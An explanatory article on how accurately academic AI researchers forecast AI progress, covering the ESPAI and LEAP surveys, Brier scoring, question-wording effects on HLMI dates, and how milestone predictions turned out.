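# How Reliably Academic Experts Outside Frontier Labs Forecast AI Progress

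## What is forecast, who the experts are, and how forecasts are scored

Forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) are claims about what AI systems will be able to do, when, and how they will affect jobs and the economy. Policymakers routinely ask experts for such forecasts. Many of these experts are university researchers who study AI or its effects but mostly do not work at the companies that build the strongest systems. How much weight a professor's forecast deserves depends more on what is being predicted, and on how accurate past forecasts by people in similar positions have been, than on the professor's title.

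### What people forecast

The most concrete forecasts concern capabilities. A researcher might predict the best score that any AI system will reach by a given date on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks such as mathematics problems. Another measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. A system with a 50% time horizon of five hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person five hours. These forecasts usually come due within a few years and can be checked against a measured number.

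Other forecasts give a date for AI that equals or surpasses people at nearly everything. This is popularly called artificial general intelligence (AGI), but researchers do not agree on a definition, so survey organisers use narrower terms. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour is reached when machines could fully take over every occupation.

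Economists more often forecast effects, such as growth, employment or inequality. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) point out in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that such forecasts also depend on a capability forecast, because anyone who predicts economic growth in 2050 needs a view on how capable AI will become and how fast it will spread through the economy. To separate expectations about AI progress from expectations about its economic effects, they asked 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies and 25 policy researchers to forecast the same economic figures under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. The experts disagreed more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how quickly AI would improve, so even a perfect forecast of benchmarks would leave the larger disagreement unresolved.

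*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates the moment when a capability first exists from its use in products and workplaces, and both of these from measurable change in society. Language models largely drafted this RAND report, and its human authors checked it. Computer scientists typically forecast when the capability will exist and economists when society will change, so a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. For example, productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories began to adopt electricity. AI may well spread faster, since companies can distribute software almost instantly, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months.

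The best evidence on whether skill at one kind of forecast carries over to another comes from outside AI. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2022), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored predictions that specialists and generalists had made in 1988 and 1997, some of them 25 years ahead. Specialists were better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes to national borders. The researchers stress that the samples were small, and geopolitics is a different subject from AI. Still, if expertise helps with one question about world politics but not with a related one, there is little reason to assume that someone who predicts benchmark scores well will also predict wages well.

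Feedback is one likely reason for such differences. Weather forecasters are among the professionals who best know how sure they should be, and Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, attribute this to a habit of making explicit predictions and revising them after quick, clear results. A researcher who forecasts benchmarks can learn in the same way, but nobody has a track record on the arrival of AGI. Sarma and colleagues also doubt that success on short-term questions transfers to such distant ones. They cite the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Its participants included subject experts and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. After months of structured debate, the two groups still disagreed substantially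 about the risks of AI. The disagreement doesn't show which group was wrong, but it suggests that a good short-term record will not settle such long-term questions.

### Who counts as an academic expert

A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. An academic expert is a researcher whose main employer is a university, who publishes on AI or its effects, and who does not work at a frontier lab.

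Both definitions have unclear boundaries. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a repeated forecasting survey of the same name (LEAP), which began in 2025. Running the survey required a rule for which companies count as "top AI labs". The rule chosen was the ten organisations behind the 20 models with the most training compute, which is the amount of calculation used in training. Under a rule like that, one very large training run can add a new company to the list.

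People are harder to classify than companies. A professor with a joint appointment who spends two days a week at a frontier lab does not count as an academic expert, despite having a university salary. Someone who left a lab for a university post last month does count, even though they recently saw systems that the public has not. A PhD student stops counting during a summer internship at a lab and counts again in the autumn. If a survey records only each person's main employer, readers cannot distinguish these people from academics who have never worked at a frontier lab. Murphy and colleagues used the main affiliation that people gave when they joined the panel, so a researcher who was invited for well-cited university papers but had since moved to a leading lab counted as industry.

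Samples of "experts" are seldom purely academic. LEAP's first three rounds drew on 339 experts, of whom 76 were computer scientists (41 of them professors), 68 were economists (54 professors), 76 worked in the AI industry and 119 worked in AI policy. The professors in the two mainly academic groups thus made up 28% of the panel. Only 20 of the 76 industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so most of the industry group was outside the frontier labs. The median LEAP forecast therefore reflects a panel in which most members are not professors and, judging by their current jobs, most have not worked at a frontier lab.

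The mixture is partly deliberate, since LEAP's organisers wanted the people policymakers would be most likely to consult. It also arises because most earlier surveys drew their participants from researchers at the leading AI conferences, where company scientists publish too. Citation counts do not separate the groups. Among LEAP members with available data, the industry respondents had a median of 9,100 citations and the computer scientists 7,100.

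The people who answer a survey can differ from those invited. Staff of the top labs made up 18% of the people Murphy and colleagues invited but 8% of those who answered. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common, made up 14% of invitees and 28% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for these imbalances, and their main results barely changed. However, reweighting can only correct for traits that have been recorded.

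### Turning an opinion into a score

A forecast can't be scored without resolution criteria, which are rules written in advance for settling a forecasting question. "AI will transform mathematics by 2030" has none, while "An AI system will score at least 90% on this benchmark by 31 December 2030, according to the benchmark's owner" comes much closer to having them. Tetlock and colleagues use the "clairvoyance test", which requires that someone who could see the future be able to answer the question without asking what it means. They concede that they did not always pass it themselves, for instance on what makes a country a "formally declared" nuclear power.

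LEAP's organisers described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each description as the best match. They then reported the answers as the probability of each scenario, which can be a very different number. A forecaster who gives rapid progress a 30% chance, but expects the panel to be nearly unanimous in 2030, would expect the share choosing "rapid" to be close to 0% or close to 100%, not 30%. The pseudonymous forum writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, argued that respondents had probably misread the long and complicated question. The LEAP team corrected the wording in its report but maintained that the major findings stood.

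Organisers of a prediction market on AGI must replace the broad idea with something they can verify. Sarma and colleagues think this narrower target is usually easier to reach, which would make the markets' dates earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions.

Most headline results are medians of the forecasters' own medians. A forecaster's median is the value they think the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below, and organisers report the middle one of these values. LEAP's experts, for example, gave a median forecast of 18% for the share of American work hours in which people will use generative AI in 2030, but a quarter of them said 9% or less and another quarter said about 30% or more. When the forecast is a date, a median of 2047 means that the forecaster sees an even chance of arrival by 2047, and they may still see a sizeable chance of arrival by 2035.

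For yes-or-no questions, the standard measure is the Brier score, after a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau who addressed the checking of weather forecasts in Brier (1950), *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

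Lower scores are better, and a forecaster's scores are averaged over many questions. Suppose Ana gives a 10% chance that an AI system will pass some test by the end of the year, and Ben gives 40%. If the system passes, Ana scores (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81 and Ben scores (0.40 − 1)² = 0.36, so Ben does better. If it fails, Ana scores 0.01 and Ben scores 0.16.

Under this formula, forecasters also get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is *p* but states *q*, the expected score is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). Only the first term depends on *q*, and it is smallest when *q* equals *p*. Murphy and colleagues use scoring rules with this property to award prizes for accuracy, whereas the organisers of many earlier surveys offered payments that did not depend on accuracy.

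Ben's better score does not show that he is well calibrated. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so about one in ten of the events given a 10% chance should occur. Ana gave the system's success a 10% chance, and it may have been the one in ten that happens. The success is four times as probable if Ben's figure was right as it is if Ana's was, which favours Ben but is far from proof. Suppose each of them repeated their own forecast on 100 questions of this type.

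| Events that happen | Ana's average score (always 10%) | Ben's average score (always 40%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 100 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 40 of 100 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

In the top row, Ana is perfectly calibrated and her score is half of Ben's, even though Ben scores better on each of the ten events that happen. Real AI forecasts rarely number in the hundreds, and their outcomes are correlated. One unexpectedly strong model can resolve a dozen benchmark questions at once, so a dozen results may hold little more information than two or three.

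Forecasts have a systematic bias when their errors tend to go in the same direction. Averaging many forecasts cancels random errors, because some are too high and others too low, but it doesn't remove a shared bias. AI forecasts may have such a bias. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes two contests, one begun in 2021 and a follow-up for 2023, in which forecasters expected less benchmark progress than occurred.

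### Simple rules and three tests

A good score may only mean that the questions were easy. Anybody can get an average Brier score below 0.05 by answering 5% to every question in a set where one in twenty comes true. Researchers therefore compare forecasters with simple rules that require no expertise. One is to predict that next year's figure will equal this year's. The other is to extend the trend by predicting that this year's change will repeat next year.

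Suppose the best score on a benchmark was 20% last year and is 35% now. A forecast that nothing changes gives 35% for next year, and a forecast that the trend continues gives 50%. A professor predicts 42%, and the result is 60%. The professor's error is 18 points, which is smaller than the 25-point error of "nothing changes" but larger than the 10-point error of "the trend continues". Beating "nothing changes" is not very hard on AI benchmarks, where scores have tended to rise, but it can be quite hard when forecasting economic growth or employment.

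The trend rule's forecast depends on which trend someone chooses. A straight line through the invented scores passes 100% within five years, which is impossible, and a curve fitted to different years would give different answers. A trend fitted to real data can also give a forecast that is too low. In December 2025 METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated a 50% time horizon of nearly five hours for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5, which Sarma and colleagues note was above the exponential trend.

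Experts in other fields have found these rules hard to beat. Gardner and Tetlock describe a study by Tetlock of some 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists, who made about 28,000 predictions. The average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than rules that predicted more of the same. Tetlock and colleagues later complained that reviewers had exaggerated the failure, since the study never showed that experts do no better than chance. AI experts, too, may know something about the future and still forecast no better than a simple extrapolation of past trends.

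Three tests apply to any set of AI forecasts: whether the forecasts match the outcomes, whether a forecaster's answers to related questions are consistent, and whether the forecaster predicts more accurately than a simple rule.

Forecasts can be checked for consistency before the outcomes are known. Tetlock and colleagues give the example of a person who sees a 1% chance of nuclear war each year. If the years are independent, the chance of at least one war in a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Someone who answers 1% for the century has averaged the yearly chances instead of compounding them, and someone who answers 100% has added them. Karger and colleagues checked whether each of their respondents' probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid progress summed to one, and whether the forecasts for the separate scenarios were consistent with the overall forecast. They invited people to revise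 answers that failed these checks, and the group results hardly changed.

Consistency is the only one of the three tests that can be applied today to forecast dates of human-level AI, because there is no outcome yet against which to score either the forecasts or a simple rule. Passing it doesn't show that the forecasts are right, since consistent answers can all be wrong. The research group AI Impacts has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) among authors at leading AI venues since 2016. In the 2023 round, the median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 2116 for full automation of labour. The two definitions seem to describe almost the same machines, so either the respondents saw a difference that justified a 69-year gap, or at least one of the dates is far off.

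## Surveys of published AI researchers and the dates they predict

AI Impacts describes ESPAI, which produced those two dates, as the longest-running survey of its kind, with rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the paper on the first round was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017. Nobody can check the dates yet, so how much weight they deserve depends on who answered and on how AI Impacts worded the questions and combined the replies.

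### From an invitation to a date

AI Impacts writes to every author it can find contact details for who published at certain leading venues in the previous year, rather than choosing experts by reputation. The first two rounds used two large machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 AI Impacts added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal, JMLR, and it used the same six venues in 2024. The authors it contacts work at companies as well as universities.

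AI Impacts keeps the invitation vague so that people with strong views on AI risk have little reason to be especially keen or reluctant to reply. In 2023 the invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress". AI Impacts also sent an announcement beforehand and many reminders, and paid respondents about $50 each. The response rate was 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that questions were assigned at random in the 2022 and 2023 rounds to keep the survey short, so no respondent saw every question. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 774 answered the one about full automation of labour. Because the assignment was random, a large difference between the answers to two questions is unlikely to come from differences between the people who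 answered them.

Respondents also received one of two forms of the timing questions at random. Half received fixed probabilities and estimated how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%, while the other half received fixed years and estimated the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. Each person kept the same form throughout the survey.

Either way, a respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability. The analysts then fit a curve, *F*(*t*), which gives the probability that HLMI will have arrived within *t* years. They take the curve from the gamma family, whose members start at zero and rise towards 100%, with a shape that depends on two adjustable numbers. For each respondent they choose the two numbers that make the following sum as small as possible, where *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ are the person's probabilities and *t*₁, *t*₂ and *t*₃ the matching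 years:

(*p*₁ − *F*(*t*₁))² + (*p*₂ − *F*(*t*₂))² + (*p*₃ − *F*(*t*₃))²

Finally, they average the respondents' curves year by year, and the headline date is the year the average curve crosses 50%. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2050 at 90%, 50% and 10%. The average is 50%, so the headline date is 2050, although only one of the three put the chance at 50%. The headline date can also differ from the median of the respondents' own medians.

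Averaging the years directly would not work, because a few people give enormous numbers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed the 2023 data and found that respondents put a 50% chance of full automation of labour 784,000 years away on average. The median answer was 70 years.

### The dates from four rounds

The table gives the years in which the average curves cross 50%.

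| Round | Respondents | HLMI | Years from survey to HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

Sources differ by a year on the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in the 2022 survey. Grace and colleagues give the date as 2060, but they also give the forecast as 37 years, which is 2059 when counted from 2022. In every other round, the date equals the survey year plus the stated number of years, so 2059 is the consistent choice. The discrepancy is unimportant and probably due to rounding, since the survey ran in the middle of 2022.

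AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The 2024 dates in the table come from the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, which took them from the paper. The answers were 21 months old when they were published, so the 2042 date reflects what researchers thought at the end of 2024, before the AI progress made since then.

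In 2023 the average forecast also gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027, whereas the 2022 round had given it that chance by 2029. If 2027 passes without HLMI, this will count only slightly against the 2023 forecast, which put a 90% chance on that outcome.

### What the shifts to earlier dates show

The HLMI date has moved earlier in every round since the first. A forecaster who uses all available information should not be able to predict the direction of the next revision. One could therefore read the pattern as evidence that researchers systematically predict dates that are too late, and subtract some years from the dates they give.

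Take a researcher who gives HLMI by 2050 a 50% chance and expects relevant news next year. Good results would raise her figure to 60%, and disappointing ones would lower it to 45%. For these numbers to fit together, she must think good results half as likely as disappointing ones:

⅓ × 60% + ⅔ × 45% = 50%

If a forecaster gives a probability of 50% today but thinks good results are likely enough to bring her average future estimate above that, she has reason to raise her estimate now. A forecaster whose probabilities keep rising year after year has probably been leaving out something she could have taken into account.

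Years without arrival should also push the date later. A forecaster in 2023 might see an even chance of HLMI within 24 years, and think the chance is the same each year until it arrives. That chance is slightly under 3% a year. If a year passes with no HLMI and no other news, the even chance is still 24 years away, so the forecast moves from 2047 to 2048. By the same reasoning, a group that said 2061 in 2016 and learned nothing in the next six years would have said 2067 in 2022. ESPAI's respondents said 2059, so although their forecast looks stable, it implies that they found the progress of those years encouraging.

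The principle holds exactly for probabilities and only roughly for 50% dates, but the shortage of data is a much bigger problem. Four survey rounds give only three revisions. If each revision were equally likely to go in either direction, all three would move the date earlier one time in eight, and the first moved it by only two years. Different people also answered each time, so the surveys don't show individual researchers repeatedly correcting themselves.

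Full automation of labour does not fit the pattern either. Its forecast date moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier in 2023 and another 18 years earlier in 2024. Someone looking only at that question in 2022 could have argued that researchers had been too optimistic. Most of the specific tasks in the 2016 survey also had later forecasts in 2023 than in 2016.

Most of the movement since 2016 therefore comes from a single jump between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. The jump seems to reflect a real change of opinion. Among respondents who received fixed probabilities, Grace and colleagues found that the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.0001). The longer list of venues doesn't explain it either, since the 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, 58% of the total, held views very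 similar to those of the full sample. But one big surprise can move thousands of forecasts in the same direction without showing that anyone had reasoned badly beforehand, so as evidence of bias the jump is closer to one observation than to 2,778 independent ones.

The further five-year shift in 2024 is more suggestive of underreaction, because people who respond too weakly to a surprise keep adjusting in the same direction afterwards. But the respondents may equally have been reacting to new results that appeared during 2024, and the dates alone don't show which explanation is right.

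Grace and colleagues also asked a question that allows a check on the forecasts without comparing survey rounds. Respondents estimated how far their own area of AI had advanced towards human-level performance since they began working in it. At the same average pace, the median area would get there in 19 years, compared with the 24 years respondents gave for HLMI when asked directly. The median area could get there even sooner, because 60% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area, and only 17% said it had been faster in the first half. But HLMI requires human-level performance at every task, including those in the slowest areas, which may take much longer than the median area. The later direct answer therefore may not mean that respondents were too cautious.

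Some newer evidence suggests that predicted dates have continued to move. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers who had published or contributed to work on AI. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22% of them said that AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% expected it in three to five years. About half also thought that reaching AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough. The poll was small, and it defined AGI as matching a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, which is much easier to satisfy than HLMI, so the results should not be treated as a fifth point in the ESPAI series.

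The record is weak evidence that the next HLMI date will be earlier than 2042, and it provides no reliable way to estimate how much earlier.

### Two wordings, 56 years apart

In the 2024 round, the predicted date was 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for full automation of labour. But full automation should come at about the same time as HLMI, or earlier, because occupations consist largely of tasks, and machines that can do every task should be able to do all or nearly all occupations.

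The gap between the answers to the two questions has been there from the start, at 75 years in 2016, 105 in 2022 and 69 in 2023. The organisers assign questions at random, so it can't be explained by pessimists happening to receive one question and optimists the other. The same population of researchers gives very different dates for what seems to be almost the same event, depending on how it is described. This suggests that many respondents have no settled date in mind and work out an answer on the spot, with the wording influencing what they consider.

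The main defence of the respondents is that the questions differ. Grace and colleagues point out that only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption. Someone who fears a war or a collapse in research funding could reasonably give a later date without that instruction. The preceding questions also differed. Before the question on full automation, respondents had to forecast when machines could take over the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and forecast when that would happen.

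This exercise may matter more than the definitions. The date of full automation depends entirely on the hardest occupation to automate, and these respondents had just been thinking about a hard one. Those who read about "every task" had no such prompt and may have pictured tasks AI was already close to doing. If so, the respondents were not careless, but this explanation gives little reason to trust the HLMI date. HLMI also depends on the hardest task, and respondents prompted to think about hard cases might have given a much later date.

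Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the gap, and Portfolio reports that it was still unexplained in 2024. The differences in wording could well justify some of it. But to justify all 56 years, a respondent would have to describe jobs that machines still could not do half a century after surpassing people at every task.

The answers also change when the timing question is asked in a different form, even if the definition stays the same. The table shows Adamczewski's figures for the median 2023 answers to both forms.

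| Form of question | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | 5, 20 and 50 years | 40, 70 and 100 years |
| Chance within 10 and 20 years | 10% and 30% | 0% and 2% |
| Chance within the longest period offered | 50% within 40 years | 10% within 50 years |

The fixed-probability question asked how many years it would take for HLMI to become 50% likely, and the median respondent answered 20. The fixed-year question asked how likely HLMI was within a given number of years, and the median respondent gave it a 30% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 40. Grace and colleagues fitted curves to the answers and averaged them, which put the 50% date at about 2040 (17 years ahead) using only the fixed-probability answers and about 2057 (34 years ahead) using only the fixed-year answers. The published date of 2047 combines the two.

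A seemingly minor change in question format therefore shifts the predicted date more than developments in AI did between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, which moved it by 12 years. This is a strong reason not to treat any single ESPAI date as precise, but a much weaker reason to dismiss the trend across rounds. AI Impacts has kept the questions almost identical and used both formats each time, so the effect of the format should largely cancel when rounds are compared. Even the later of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, was below the combined figure of 37 years from 2022.

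### What changes when someone else analyses the answers

Adamczewski's reanalysis, published on the AI Impacts website, shows how much the headline forecast depends on how the answers are analysed. He treats HLMI and full automation as two wordings of one question and gives them equal weight. He also takes the median of the individual curves in each year, instead of the mean used in the original analysis. This gives a 20% chance that machines can do all tasks or occupations by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. His 50% date is 26 years later than the published one for HLMI, though both analyses use the same survey responses.

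Nearly all of that difference comes from combining the two questions. When Adamczewski applied his methods to each question separately, the 50% dates were very similar to the originals. Using the median mainly makes the curve steeper, which makes the group appear more confident. He says he has very low confidence that using it is an improvement.

Adamczewski also checked how much the choice of gamma curves affected the forecast. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it cannot always match a respondent's three answers, and some of the fits were poor. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. When he used more flexible curves that match all three answers exactly, the group's forecast barely changed.

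He argues for combining the questions partly because of how people use the results. He looked at 20 articles citing the preprint of the 2023 survey and found seven that gave either date. Six of them gave only the HLMI date, so their readers would not learn from them that the same survey also produced a date of 2116 for full automation. None gave only the full automation date.

Neither group of respondents gave the combined date of 2073. If their answers conflict because one wording misled people, averaging them keeps half of the error. It makes more sense to report both dates, as Grace and colleagues do, and to treat the gap between them as a rough measure of the survey's imprecision.

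Adamczewski's most useful addition is showing how much respondents disagree. In effect, a quarter of them gave less than a 1% chance that all tasks or occupations would be automated by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%. The narrow band around the average curve in the original graphs shows only how precisely the survey measures the average, though a casual reader could mistake it for the range of expert opinion. The band became narrower in 2023 because more people answered, not because respondents agreed more.

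The 50% date for full automation is unstable because respondents are so divided. For the years 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of respondents with probabilities near zero and another with probabilities near 100%. Averaging the two produces a very flat curve, which by his calculation with the original method rises from 20% in 2051 to 50% in 2110 and does not reach 80% until 2843. On a curve this flat, a fairly small number of people moving from one cluster to the other can shift the 50% date by decades. This probably explains much of why the date rose from 2136 to 2164 and then fell to 2116, and it means that the 48-year drop in 2023 reflected a smaller change in opinion than its size suggests.

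### Who answered and who is missing

About 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not take part. A low response rate is normal for a survey of this size. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was around 10%. A low rate distorts the results only if the views of people who reply differ from the views of those who don't.

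AI Impacts checked for non-response bias in its 2023 survey by looking up details of many people who had not replied. Women responded at about two-thirds of the overall rate, but they made up only around a tenth of the population, so the effect on the results must be limited. People with first degrees from Asia responded at 84% of the overall rate and expected HLMI significantly sooner than people who had studied in North America, so full participation would probably have made the predicted date slightly earlier.

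Enthusiasts do not seem to have dominated the sample, since only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human machines would arrive. In 2023, 95% of those who began the survey finished it, so sceptics giving up halfway could have caused little bias. AI Impacts' most detailed checks concern answers about human extinction, where respondents who had thought little about the subject gave the same median as everyone else. Those checks are reassuring about who took part, but they do not test the predicted dates directly.

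The 2024 round is weaker in this respect. Portfolio reports 2,052 replies to 19,874 invitations, a 10% response rate, compared with 15% the year before. AI Impacts removed 472 replies from people it had invited by mistake, leaving 1,580 for analysis. People who declined the survey could use a link to explain why, but only 12 did. Two of the 12 said that one of their reasons was to prevent consequences they expected from such research. Twelve explanations are far too few to show whether the researchers who did not take part would have given different dates.

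Sarma and colleagues suggest that these surveys may also over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. People who doubt that AI will get far may be less likely to make a career of it, and those who don't would be missing from a sample of AI authors even if everyone invited responded.

Portfolio reports that, according to the 2024 paper, researchers at frontier labs are probably under-represented because their employers have been publishing less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its list. A scientist who trains the strongest models but published nothing in 2023 could not have been invited to the 2024 round. If lab researchers expect faster progress than academics do, their under-representation makes the ESPAI date later than a survey of the whole field would produce. The shift from 2047 to 2042 would also understate how far the field's opinion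 had moved, because the sample would have been losing some of the people who predict the earliest dates.

The same absence matters less to a reader who mainly wants to know what academics think, because it makes the sample more academic. The headline dates still combine answers from university researchers and company authors. But AI Impacts contacts thousands of people chosen by a fixed rule, repeats its questions and reports how the wording affects the answers. This makes ESPAI a fairly good measure of academic opinion, provided that one quotes both dates and remembers when the answers were given. It is a weaker measure of opinion across the whole field, and probably weaker in 2024 than in 2016, when the labs published more of their work.

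## How survey predictions of specific milestones turned out

Researchers have also predicted when AI will reach milestones much narrower than HLMI, such as writing a good school essay. Many of those dates have passed, so we can check these predictions, but we can't yet check the ones for HLMI.

### The older record

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, analysed 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. They reported that experts contradicted each other considerably, and that their predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from older predictions that had already failed. Both groups most often put AI 15 to 25 years in the future. In *AI timeline prediction data*, Armstrong describes having to decide, when building the database of predictions, whether phrases like "within thirty years" meant a range or an end date.

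Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 comparison of experts with non-experts rested on an error. Katja Grace, who runs AI Impacts, noticed that the published data did not record who was an expert. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) explains that Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column describing how each person arrived at a prediction. The entry "expert authority" covered experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on expert opinion. Experts who argued from a model ended up among the non-experts. Five people, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, accepted the correction and noted that Grace could find the error only because the data was public.

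Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by type of person, and Grace published the result. AI researchers put 27% of their predictions 10 to 25 years ahead and 23% more than 75 years ahead. People working specifically on AGI put 54% and 8% in those ranges, and people who were neither researchers nor futurists put 13% and 50%. Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". The groups do seem to have given different dates, so the correction removes a reason to think that experts know no more than other people, but it doesn't show that the experts' dates were better.

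### Twelve milestones

The 2016 and 2022 rounds of ESPAI asked when AI would be able to do 32 specific things, and the 2023 round added seven more. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that 82% of the 2016 respondents worked in academia and 21% in industry, so a few did both. Some milestone questions went to as few as 24 people.

In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), the writer Scott Alexander compared the 2016 and 2022 predictions with what had happened. The table uses the median dates he gives and his judgement of when AI first achieved each task. "Too late" means AI achieved the task before the predicted year, so respondents underestimated progress.

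| Task | Predicted in 2016 | Predicted in 2022 | First achieved | Error in 2016 | Error in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 | None | 8 years too late |
| Write simple Python code | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 | 5 years too late | 4 years too late |
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert | 2021 | 2026–27 | 2022 | 1 year too early | 4–5 years too late |
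| Give good answers to questions without a definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 | 4 years too late | 10 years too late |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 | None | 2 years too late |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2024 | Not by mid-2023 | At least 3 years too early | Not yet due |
| Fold laundry as well as a shop employee | 2021–22 | 2027 | Not by mid-2023 | At least 1 year too early | Not yet due |
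| Beat the best Go players after no more practice games than they have played | 2024–25 | 2032 | Not by mid-2023 | Not yet due | Not yet due |
| Compose a song good enough for the US Top 40 | 2026 | 2029 | Not by mid-2023 | Not yet due | Not yet due |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2051 | 2027 | Not by mid-2023 | Not yet due | Not yet due |
| Prove theorems publishable in top journals | 2066 | 2037 | Not by mid-2023 | Not yet due | Not yet due |
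| Build a payment-processing website from scratch | Not asked | 2028 or earlier (2023 survey) | Not judged | – | Not yet due |

Respondents to the survey by Grace and colleagues gave AI at least an even chance of being able to build a payment site by 2028.

Alexander's verdicts only cover the period up to mid-2023, so "not yet due" means not due by then. The dates forecast in the 2016 survey for Go and the hit song have since passed. Respondents to that survey expected 20 of the 32 milestones within ten years, a period that ended in mid-2026, so new verdicts could now test most of its predictions.

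AI has advanced quickly in mathematics since Alexander wrote. Grace and colleagues note that AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, won a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, OpenAI's o3 model then raised the best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level problems, from 2% to 25% within months of the benchmark's release that November. The 2016 survey's dates of 2051 for matching the best Putnam entrants and 2066 for routinely proving new theorems now look far too late, although neither result amounts to reaching those milestones. Respondents in 2022 had already given dates 24 and 29 years earlier.

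### Why the 2016 survey looked accurate

Alexander counted six 2016 predictions that were too early and six that were too late, and concluded there was no consistent bias. Going strictly by the dates he prints, eight were too early, one by only half a year, but the split is still fairly balanced. Only one outcome fell outside the range between the dates by which respondents gave a 10% and a 90% chance of success. They were 90% sure that AI would beat the best Angry Birds players by 2022, and it had not.

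Levermore (2023), writing for AI Impacts, checked all 32 milestones in February 2023 and judged that AI had reached ten. The respondents' probabilities implied about nine. Their Brier score, for which lower is better, was 0.21. It would have been about 0.27 if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected each to take two-thirds as long. On average, then, their dates were not much too early or too late.

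But 0.21 is only slightly better than the 0.22 that someone would have scored by giving every milestone the same 28% chance. That person would also have expected nine of the 32, without knowing which ones were easier. Levermore's method is a little unfair to the respondents, because it treats a forecast of 10% within five years and 50% within ten as still being 10% after five and a half years. He estimates that such shortcuts raised the score by 5–10%, so a fairer figure might be 0.19 or 0.20.

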